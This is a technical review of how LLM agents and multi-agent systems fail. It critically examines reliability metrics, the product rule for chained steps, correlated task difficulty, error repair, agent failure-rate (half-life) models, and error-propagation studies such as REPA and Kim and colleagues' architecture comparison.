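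The word "small" is hard to interpret because accuracy and reliability use different scales. Imagine a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, follows the same steps every time and always reports 50% confidence. Over five runs, it scores 0.2 on outcome consistency but 1 for its steps and resources, for a consistency of 0.73. Its predictability is 0.75, and its robustness is close to 1 because rewording a question doesn't affect a coin toss. Its overall reliability is about 0.83, higher than the dashboard's average across the two benchmarks for nine of the 15 real models. Since a useless program can score this high, a rise from 0.70 to 0.89 may be more important than it looks.

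Predictability clearly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. On tau-bench, predictability accounts for about five sixths of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude 3 Haiku in overall reliability. Much of that lead probably exists because GPT-5.5 solves more tasks, and a confident agent that solves more tasks is wrong less often.

### Is reliability just another word for ability?

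One objection to the profile is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. This is true of an agent that never fails, which is perfectly consistent and can safely claim certainty, and nearly true of one that rarely fails. Once the 1/K floor is removed, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2μ − 1)², where μ is pass@1. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must score at least 0.96, but one that succeeds 80% of the time can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

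Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. The Thinkingbox results support this reply, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost tied on single attempts but differed greatly in consistency.

The reply is weaker for a company that needs an agent for one fixed job, because harder benchmarks don't make that job harder. If the agent gets 99% of the company's requests right, measuring its outcome consistency would add little. The company would still need to know how serious the failures in the other 1% are, and whether accuracy stays at 99% when customers phrase their requests differently.

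A second objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that can take several routes to an answer may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to reweight or leave out measures that conflict with their goals. Developers should probably leave out outcome consistency when they choose a searcher whose failures the orchestrator can recognise and retry.

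The choice of weights is also subjective, as Rabanser and colleagues say, and they recommend looking at the individual measures that matter for each use. The coin-tossing program supports that advice, since its randomness is obvious from its 0.2 for outcome consistency but not from its overall score of 0.83.

The study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce quite different profiles, and they plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This limitation matters most for tool faults, because a scaffold that retries failed calls can make any model look robust. They also tested only single agents, and list how errors spread between agents as future work.

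## Chains of steps: when failures multiply and when they do not

Each sub-agent in a system works on the previous one's output, so developers often estimate the system's reliability by multiplying the success rates of its steps. For twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the estimate is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Many papers use this product rule. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses it to argue that a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete only 36.6% of 100-step workflows. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies it to a measured success rate of 97.08% for calls across the boundaries of a clinical workflow, which gives about an 86% chance that five calls all succeed and a 74% chance for ten. The paper adds that real rates may be better or worse, because one outage can break several calls, while a retry or a person can recover a failed one.

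The rule also shows how long a chain can be. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the length at which success falls to a chosen level s as

ln(s) / ln(p),

where p is the accuracy of each step. For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that accuracy stays the same from step to step, and that any error ruins the result because no later step repairs it. None of these assumptions is generally true of agents.

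Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the right success rate for the chain if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If each factor is instead the step's average success rate, the result can be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps depend on the same coin toss. The chain succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, but multiplying the average rates gives 25% in both cases.

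### When the same tasks are hard for every sub-agent

A searcher and a writer don't share a coin, but they do share a task, and an obscure question may be hard for both. Let aᵢ be the chance that the searcher succeeds on task i, and bᵢ the chance that the writer succeeds on it once it has correct notes. If chance errors in the two steps are unrelated, the chain succeeds on that task with probability aᵢbᵢ. Now write a and b for the averages over all tasks and expand:

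aᵢbᵢ = ab + a(bᵢ − b) + b(aᵢ − a) + (aᵢ − a)(bᵢ − b).

The two middle terms average to zero over the tasks, which leaves

chance that both succeed = ab + the average of (aᵢ − a)(bᵢ − b).

The last term is the covariance of the two success rates. It is positive when the sub-agents tend to do well on the same tasks. For two runs of a single agent, it is the between-task variance.

Suppose half the tasks are hard, and each of the two sub-agents in a chain always succeeds on the easy tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the hard ones. Each sub-agent averages 80%, so the product rule gives the chain a 64% success rate. The chain actually succeeds on all the easy tasks and on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the hard ones, or 68% overall. The covariance between the two success rates is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because both are 20 points above average on easy tasks and 20 points below average on hard ones.

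The effect can be much larger in a longer chain. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each of twenty steps succeeds 100% of the time on easy tasks and 90% of the time on hard ones. The average is still 95% per step, and multiplying that average across twenty steps gives a 36% success rate for the chain. But the chain actually succeeds on every easy task and about 12% of the hard ones, which is 56% overall.

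The same covariance makes a backup less useful. Suppose the assistant has two searchers with the success rates above and needs only one of them to find the answer. Multiplying their average failure rates gives an estimate of 4% for how often both fail. They never fail together on easy tasks, but they do on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of hard ones, so both fail on 8% of all tasks.

For the same average success rates, sub-agents that struggle with the same tasks make a chain more reliable but are less useful as backups for each other. If each sub-agent's hard tasks are easy for the other, a chain of the two would succeed only 60% of the time, but as backups they would never both fail. A developer who adds a second searcher should therefore look for one that succeeds where the first fails, even if its average is slightly lower.

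Using the same model for both searchers makes that less likely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail at once for the same reason.

Khanal and colleagues argue the opposite about chains, deriving an upper limit on the success rate that falls as errors become more positively correlated. For two steps, each with a 20% error rate, and a covariance of 0.04 between their errors, their limit is about 64%, but such a chain succeeds 68% of the time. Correlation does make the number of errors vary more between runs, as they say, but if the average number of errors stays the same, bunching them into fewer runs leaves more runs with none.

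Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulation in which agents do household tasks through text commands. For both models they tested, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the actual success rate beyond the first few steps. The evidence was much weaker when a model answered chains of questions, where only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation between errors, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

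### Accuracy that falls along the way

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its trials. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for mistakes to appear in more than half of the trials.

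The researchers then replaced the record of earlier turns with one containing a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors reduced it further. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, did not become less accurate after seeing earlier mistakes. They also completed far longer chains in a single turn, with over 2,100 steps for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

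The two causes affect the product rule differently. If accuracy falls even after a perfect start, multiplying first-step accuracies overestimates the chain's reliability. If accuracy falls only after a mistake, the chance of a perfect run doesn't change, because the run has already failed by then. But the later steps have a lower average accuracy, so multiplying the averages underestimates the chain's reliability. Errors that follow from other errors matter more when a later step could have corrected the earlier mistake.

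### What repair changes

A writer that notices an impossible birth year can ask for another search, so an early error need not be fatal. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error into correct work and a 20% chance of repairing work that contains one. If q is the chance that the work is correct before a step, then afterwards it is

0.95q + 0.20(1 − q).

This chance stops changing when a step spoils correct work as often as it repairs incorrect work, or 0.05q = 0.20(1 − q), which gives q = 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 80%. If the work starts out correct, the chance after t steps is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75ᵗ, or about 85% after five steps. After twenty steps it is about 80%, compared with 36% under the product rule, and further steps change it very little.

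In this model, every error can be repaired. If one error in five is permanent, such as a payment to the wrong person, the chance that the final work is correct falls to about 70% after twenty steps and 36% after a hundred. Repairing the other errors slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because the permanent ones accumulate.

It also assumes that the chance of repair doesn't depend on how old the error is, although an error that several sub-agents have built on may be harder to find. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, show how to test this kind of assumption. They sort the steps of recorded runs into a few states, add permanent end states for success and failure, and estimate how often an agent moves from each state to the others. They then check whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction. On seven sets of controlled traces,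 their predicted success curves came within 0.053 of the observed ones, but they have not yet validated the method on raw trajectories from SWE-bench or tau-bench.

Real repair rates may be lower than 20%. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, studied a commercial assistant made by his own company, Leni. After the assistant edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates it, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the result with the request. The checker caught about 20% of the errors and the assistant fixed about 75% of those, so about 15% of all errors were repaired, which rescued six of 400 tasks.

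Dastidar also gives a formula for a check after every step. If p is the original accuracy, c the chance of catching an error, r the chance of fixing a caught error, f the chance of a false alarm and b the chance that a false alarm leads to damage, then the new accuracy is

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Here each error is either fixed immediately or never fixed, so the product rule still applies, with a higher p. If the measured rates held for every step and the checker introduced no new errors, per-step accuracy would rise from 95% to 95.75%, and success over twenty steps would rise from 36% to 42%.

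False alarms can easily cancel this gain because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. In this example, the check makes things worse if it damages more than about 0.8% of correct steps. Dastidar observed no such damage on the spreadsheet tasks.

A checker is also a kind of backup, so it works best when it doesn't share the first agent's weaknesses. When Dastidar replaced the small checker with the model that had edited the spreadsheet, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. These numbers are small and he calls the comparison preliminary, but the direction matches what the covariance result predicts.

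### Longer tasks in 23,392 runs

Khanal and colleagues studied how success changes with task length on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by the time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

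In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. When the researchers gave partial credit for completed parts of a task, software scores fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

The number of steps may explain much of this contrast. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25. But long software runs were more likely to hit the limits on steps and input text, so some may have ended before the agent made a fatal mistake.

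Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the product rule predicts, but their results don't show a general departure from the rule in either direction. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of long ones. The rule predicts 33% (0.758⁴) if a long task is treated as four short ones. However, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. On medium tasks, treated as two short ones, six did worse. These comparisons depend on the rough guess that a long task equals four short ones.

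The paper also recommends dividing long tasks into short ones. It estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on very long tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on short ones. But 92.9% is the chance of completing one part. If a task has four parts and nobody checks them, the product rule gives a success rate of about 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% for the undivided task. Dividing a task helps if the orchestrator can tell when a part has failed and retry it. With one independent retry for each failed part, the success rate would be about 98%.

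### A variance measure that follows the average

Khanal and colleagues also propose a "variance amplification factor" to show whether longer tasks make agents less predictable from run to run. For each model, they calculate the success rate on every task, then divide the variance of these rates across long and very long tasks by the variance across short and medium tasks.

This mainly measures how much tasks differ from one another. Suppose an agent always gets the same result when it repeats a task, and it solves a share p of the tasks. The variance across tasks is then p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. If p falls from 94% to 83%, the variance more than doubles, even though no result changes between runs.

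The last column of the table shows the factor that each model would have if its results never changed between runs.

| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from averages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
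| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The averages alone nearly reproduce the reported factors. Khanal and colleagues notice that strong models have high factors and weak models have low ones. They call a high factor a sign of capability and advise developers to prefer models that combine it with high success on long tasks. But a model that solved 94% of both the shorter and the longer tasks could have a factor of about 1 and would look worse than MiniMax M2.5. Comparing within-task variance on long and short tasks would answer the original question, and the three runs per task are enough to estimate that variance.

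### Do agents have a half-life?

The product rule has a continuous version that uses time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

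2^(−t/h).

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance on a one-hour task has a 25% chance on a two-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 50 seconds.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR had compared agents' success rates with human working times on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. He found that his half-life curve fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal statistical comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80% rate on tasks that take them 15 minutes, while the half-life model predicts an 80% rate at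 19 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%. A constant failure rate implies a ratio of only about three. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his model was probably wrong. A new analysis had fitted the more flexible curve

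exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the failure rate (or hazard) is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, at around 0.6, and people at 0.37. Ord also pointed out that this curve and METR's fit about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on how short a task must be for 99% success.

A falling curve can be misleading, however, for a reason Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have a half-life of two hours. Together they give a 48% success rate on one-hour tasks. Squaring that rate predicts 23% for two-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 28%, because most successes on long tasks come from the easier half. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task. This is the same effect of shared difficulty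 that raised the success rate of the twenty-step chain.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises within tasks, because all three can produce the same curve. Repeated runs can help distinguish them. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, one run succeeds with probability exp(−λt) and two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a similar task twice as long. So if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, pass^2 on one-hour tasks should equal pass@1 on two-hour tasks. A higher pass^2 suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, and a lower one suggests that it falls.

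Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear case of a falling rate, although that doesn't rule one out. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older release and, in the newer release, for three of the five strong models that had enough runs from separate batches. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten strong models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

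A rising rate could mean that errors build up, or that an agent's difficulties grow faster than the time a person needs. Repeated runs that share a hidden fault would also look like a rising rate, because they agree more often than independent runs do. These explanations cannot be separated using METR's data, since each task comes in only one length. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

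## Which arrangements spread errors: a comparison of architectures and an error-injection test

Sub-agents can work in a chain, work side by side, report to an orchestrator or discuss one another's answers, and an error can reach the final result by different routes in each arrangement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compares four multi-agent arrangements with a single agent. The 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

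In the independent arrangement, three agents attempt the task without exchanging messages, and a final step merges their answers. With central coordination, an orchestrator gives work to three sub-agents and reviews what they return, for up to five rounds. In peer exchange, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on a common answer. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator but also lets the sub-agents send each other some messages. The research assistant, with its planner, searcher and writer, uses central coordination.

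Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted the first four benchmarks in the table, and eight models attempted the last two. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for two of the arrangements.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
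| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Kim and colleagues report each result as a percentage change from the single agent's performance. The largest gain was 80.8% (28 percentage points), from central coordination on Finance Agent, and the largest loss was 70.0% (40 points), from independent agents on PlanCraft. The average change across all six benchmarks and four arrangements was −0.3%.

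The researchers attribute the contrast to how well the tasks divide. In a financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. All four arrangements did worse than a single agent in PlanCraft, where each crafting step changes the materials available for the next, so agents working in parallel lose track of them.

Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that a single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as central coordination and 5.0 times as many as the hybrid. Since the average success rates were almost the same, the larger systems must have used roughly three to five times as many tokens. The equal budget may cover only part of the text the agents generated. If so, extra computation could explain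 some of the gain on Finance Agent, though not the losses on PlanCraft.

### An error amplification of 17.2

The study also gives each arrangement a figure for error amplification. It is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer exchange, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for central coordination, with the single agent as the baseline at 1.0. A reader could easily conclude that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as one agent. The first version of the paper even defined amplification that way, as

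failure rate of the system / failure rate of a single agent.

But a failure rate can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails on at most 1/17.2, or 5.8%, of tasks. On the first four benchmarks, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so the ratio could not be higher than 1/0.534, or about 1.9. The actual ratio was 1.18 (0.630/0.534) for independent agents and 1.01 for central coordination. Even an amplification of 4.4 would require a single agent to fail on at most 23% of tasks, and the lowest average failure rate on any of the six benchmarks was 37%.

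In the 2026 version, Kim and colleagues keep the ratio of failure rates as a "task-level" measure and describe the 17.2 as a separate "trace-level" measure from "execution-trace token analysis", meaning it comes from the text of the trajectories. They explain the trace-level measure in words but give no formula, so it is unclear exactly what happens 17.2 times as often.

Other counts in the paper are easier to interpret and lead to different conclusions. Independent agents had a factual error rate only 4.6% higher than a single agent's. Arrangements in which agents check each other's work had error rates 22.7% lower on average. By this count, central coordination reduces errors, although its amplification of 4.4 suggests that it multiplies them.

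The paper also sorts errors by type. Agents omitted previously established information in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, 11.2% with peer exchange and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, affected 12.4% of cases in the hybrid arrangement and 1.8% under central coordination. These figures are more useful to a system designer than the amplification figures because they point to problems that could be fixed.

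Kim and colleagues give each arrangement one amplification figure and apply it to every benchmark. Independent agents therefore have an amplification of 17.2 both on Finance Agent, where they did 57% better than a single agent, and on PlanCraft, where they did 70% worse. Unsurprisingly, amplification did not significantly predict success in the study's statistical model (p = 0.658). Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between arrangements better than the spread of errors does. But those measures also have one value per arrangement, so the data can't clearly separate the explanations.

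### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as overhead. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). In the first version, which used four benchmarks, R² was 0.513.

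The coordination measures add little to this fit. A simpler equation that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360. The full equation has 16 more parameters but raises R² by only 0.013, much less than the standard deviation of its R² across subsets of the data (0.170).

The same equation reportedly picks the best of the five options, including the single agent, for 87% of held-out configurations. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a model based on ability alone was right 54%. The 87% is compatible with the 0.373 because picking the best option only requires the right order, so an equation that overestimates every option by 20 points still picks the right one.

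The 87% comes from configurations on the same benchmarks that the equation was fitted to, though, and the equation did much worse with new models. Kim and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best with all three, succeeding on 56% of tasks. The hybrid achieved 39%, 44% and 40%, while the best arrangement each time was either central coordination or peer exchange, with 48% to 50%. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid also did worse than a single agent, which succeeded on 45% of tasks.

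The evidence is weaker than it looks for the paper's most confident conclusion, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The coefficient that passes the strictest test links a single agent's success to the system's success. It is positive, so it shows only that tasks which suit one agent also tend to suit several. The claim of diminishing returns depends on a different coefficient, for the interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents. Its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The rule did fit 94% of the model and benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each of those had only 20 tasks, and a typical success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A developer could use the 45% threshold as a reason to test a single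 agent first, but would still need to compare it with a multi-agent system.

Kim and colleagues also report a smaller result relevant to which part of a system to upgrade. On BrowseComp-Plus, they combined a strong and a weak model from the same company under central coordination. With the strong model as orchestrator and the weak one as sub-agents, success rates were 19% for OpenAI, 37% for Anthropic and 18% for Google. With the roles reversed, they were 21%, 42% and 23%. On 100 tasks, each of these differences could easily be chance, but all three favor the stronger sub-agents, so it is sensible to consider upgrading the sub-agents first.

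### Errors in a shared source and errors at one agent

An experimenter can insert an error into a system to see its effects as it moves through. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen models in six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a limited number of feedback rounds, and a mesh. The main experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

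A language model changed only one small detail in the text, such as a name, date or quantity. In one condition, every agent that read the shared input received the altered version. In the other, only one agent did.

An error in the shared input lowered accuracy, averaged over the six workflows, by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error at one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every workflow before the errors were added, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

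The effect of a shared error also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. In a test without errors, the mesh would have looked slightly better despite being much more fragile.

A shared error is a common-cause failure. Agents may correct or outvote one that reads a wrong date, but if they all read the same wrong date, adding more agents only increases the support for it. A backup searcher should therefore consult a different source than the first searcher did.

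A shared error also reaches more agents in this comparison, so some of the larger loss may come from the number of altered inputs rather than from agents receiving the same error. Giving every agent a different wrong fact would separate the two effects. If accuracy then fell by much less than 16 to 27 points, agreement on the same wrong fact would be the main problem.

### How REPA combines the agents' responses

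Yu and colleagues also propose REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method meant to measure how each agent responds to errors and use those measurements to predict how much an error will change the system's final output.

The test first runs each question twice, once with the original text and once with the altered text, keeping everything else the same. The original run doesn't have to produce the right answer. Another language model, the observer, then compares the two runs. For each agent, it scores from 0 to 1 how much the input changed and how much the output changed, with separate scores for factual errors, made-up content, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

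The next step is to fit two relationships for each agent:

change in input = A × changes in the source text and in the outputs of earlier agents

change in output = M × change in input.

A describes how much of an earlier change reaches the agent, and M is the factor by which the agent scales that change, so an M below 1 means that the agent dampens it. A and M are matrices because there are four scores, and a change in one score can affect another. Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices with a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients and allows no negative ones.

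The last step is to follow a new error through the workflow. Suppose there is only one score, and the altered text differs from the original by 0.8. The searcher reads the altered text and has an M of 0.5, so its notes change by 0.4. Suppose also that the writer's A for those notes is 0.9 and its M is 0.6. Its input then changes by 0.36, and its answer changes by about 0.22.

Suppose the writer also reads the altered text directly, with an A of 0.5 for that route. This adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to the change in the writer's input, for a total of 0.76, and its answer changes by about 0.46. The same error has about twice the effect because it arrives by two routes. In a workflow with feedback, REPA treats each round as a new set of agents, so every change moves forward and the calculation ends.

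After the first measurement, REPA uses only predicted changes, so any change at one agent that the fitted relationships don't explain carries into the predictions for all later agents.

The linear form has no negative coefficients, so changes that arrive by different routes can only add up. This leaves out an important case, in which a second message reduces the effect of the first. For example, an agent that receives two conflicting birth years may notice the conflict and look for a third source.

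### Good rankings, imprecise sizes

Yu and colleagues compared REPA with a direct method, which fits one matrix from the change in the source to the change in the final output and ignores the agents in between. They tested both on questions not used for fitting. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ordered all the test conditions correctly, from smallest effect to largest.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct |
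|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA is much better at ranking and only slightly better at predicting sizes. An average error of more than 0.2 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The two results differ partly because the rankings use averages over many questions, while the errors are for individual outputs, which vary more. REPA could therefore help a developer decide which of two workflows is more sensitive to errors, but its estimate for a single answer would be rough.

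The direct method is also handicapped because it uses the same matrix for shared and local errors, so it predicts the same effect for a given change whether all the agents read it or only one does. REPA, however, takes into account where the error enters. Placement made a very large difference to accuracy, so this information alone may account for much of REPA's lead. Comparing REPA with a direct method that has separate matrices for shared and local errors would show how much the agents' individual responses add.

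The results also depend on the subject. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, from seven fields of knowledge and three existing sets of questions, with 150 questions in each. Rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The average error was 0.02 on questions about DNA and 0.39 on questions about photosynthesis, even though the rank correlation for photosynthesis was still 0.82.

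REPA predicts changes in content, not failures. If a writer rephrases a paragraph because its notes have changed, the content score may be high even though the answer is still right. If it only changes 156 BC to 165 BC, the score may be low even though the answer is now wrong. Yu and colleagues say that their scores are not probabilities of failure, so a developer can't use them in the product rule or to estimate a success rate.

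Another weakness is that the observer in the prediction tests was told about the inserted error, though it was also instructed not to treat that information as evidence. This may have biased it toward finding the expected changes. Yu and colleagues later compared several possible observers with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The one they chose agreed well with these models on factual errors (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and less well on made-up content (0.60). But this check used a different scoring procedure, and they acknowledge that it doesn't validate the earlier measurements.

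A related calculation can help find a faulty agent by identifying one whose work deteriorated more than the changes in its input would explain. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. In a separate test, restoring one agent chosen this way raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of the undamaged system. However, the disabled agents produced a message that no answer was available, which is much easier to trace than a plausible wrong date.

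### What traces and interventions can show

Most research on failures in multi-agent systems starts from the trajectories, or traces, of ordinary runs. A widely used list of failure types comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the list is based on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model.

According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), the list has 14 types in three groups. The first group covers problems with the system's design, such as agents that ignore their assigned task or have no clear condition for stopping. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's input or drifting from the task. The third covers missing or incorrect checks of the result.

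The list gives developers a shared vocabulary, but its percentages for individual types need care because they changed between revisions. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on what agents hand over to each other, leaves them out for this reason. The types also depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents with a common orchestrator and workspace. When each agent keeps its own private records, some of the listed types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way, and other failures occur that aren't on the list.

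Traces can suggest how an arrangement leads to a failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. On another question, the later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

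It is harder to tell from a trace whether an error caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 types to its own agents and found that incorrect checking best separated failed runs from successful ones. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect checking appeared in 94% of failed traces, but also in 50% of successful ones. It is a warning sign, but some of the failed runs might have failed even with perfect checking, because the agents never found the right answer.

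*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses finished traces to estimate the chance that each agent was wrong. The method estimates two effects for every message, one for when the sender was right and one for when it was wrong. It can therefore represent an agent that corrects a mistake or overrides a correct answer, which REPA cannot do because its coefficients are positive. In tests with small Qwen3 models, it scored about 0.05 higher than a method that ignored incoming messages at separating right from wrong final answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such estimates could help people decide which answers to recheck, but they describe associations in past runs, so they don't show what would happen if someone changed a message.

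Studies define "amplification" differently. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the last agent's score for unsupported claims divided by the first agent's. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.644. On this measure errors shrank along the chain, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. One possible reason is that the score is an average over all the claims in a response, so an agent that adds several safe claims lowers it even if the original error remains. The 0.644 can't be compared with the 17.2 for independent agents, and neither is a ratio of failure rates.

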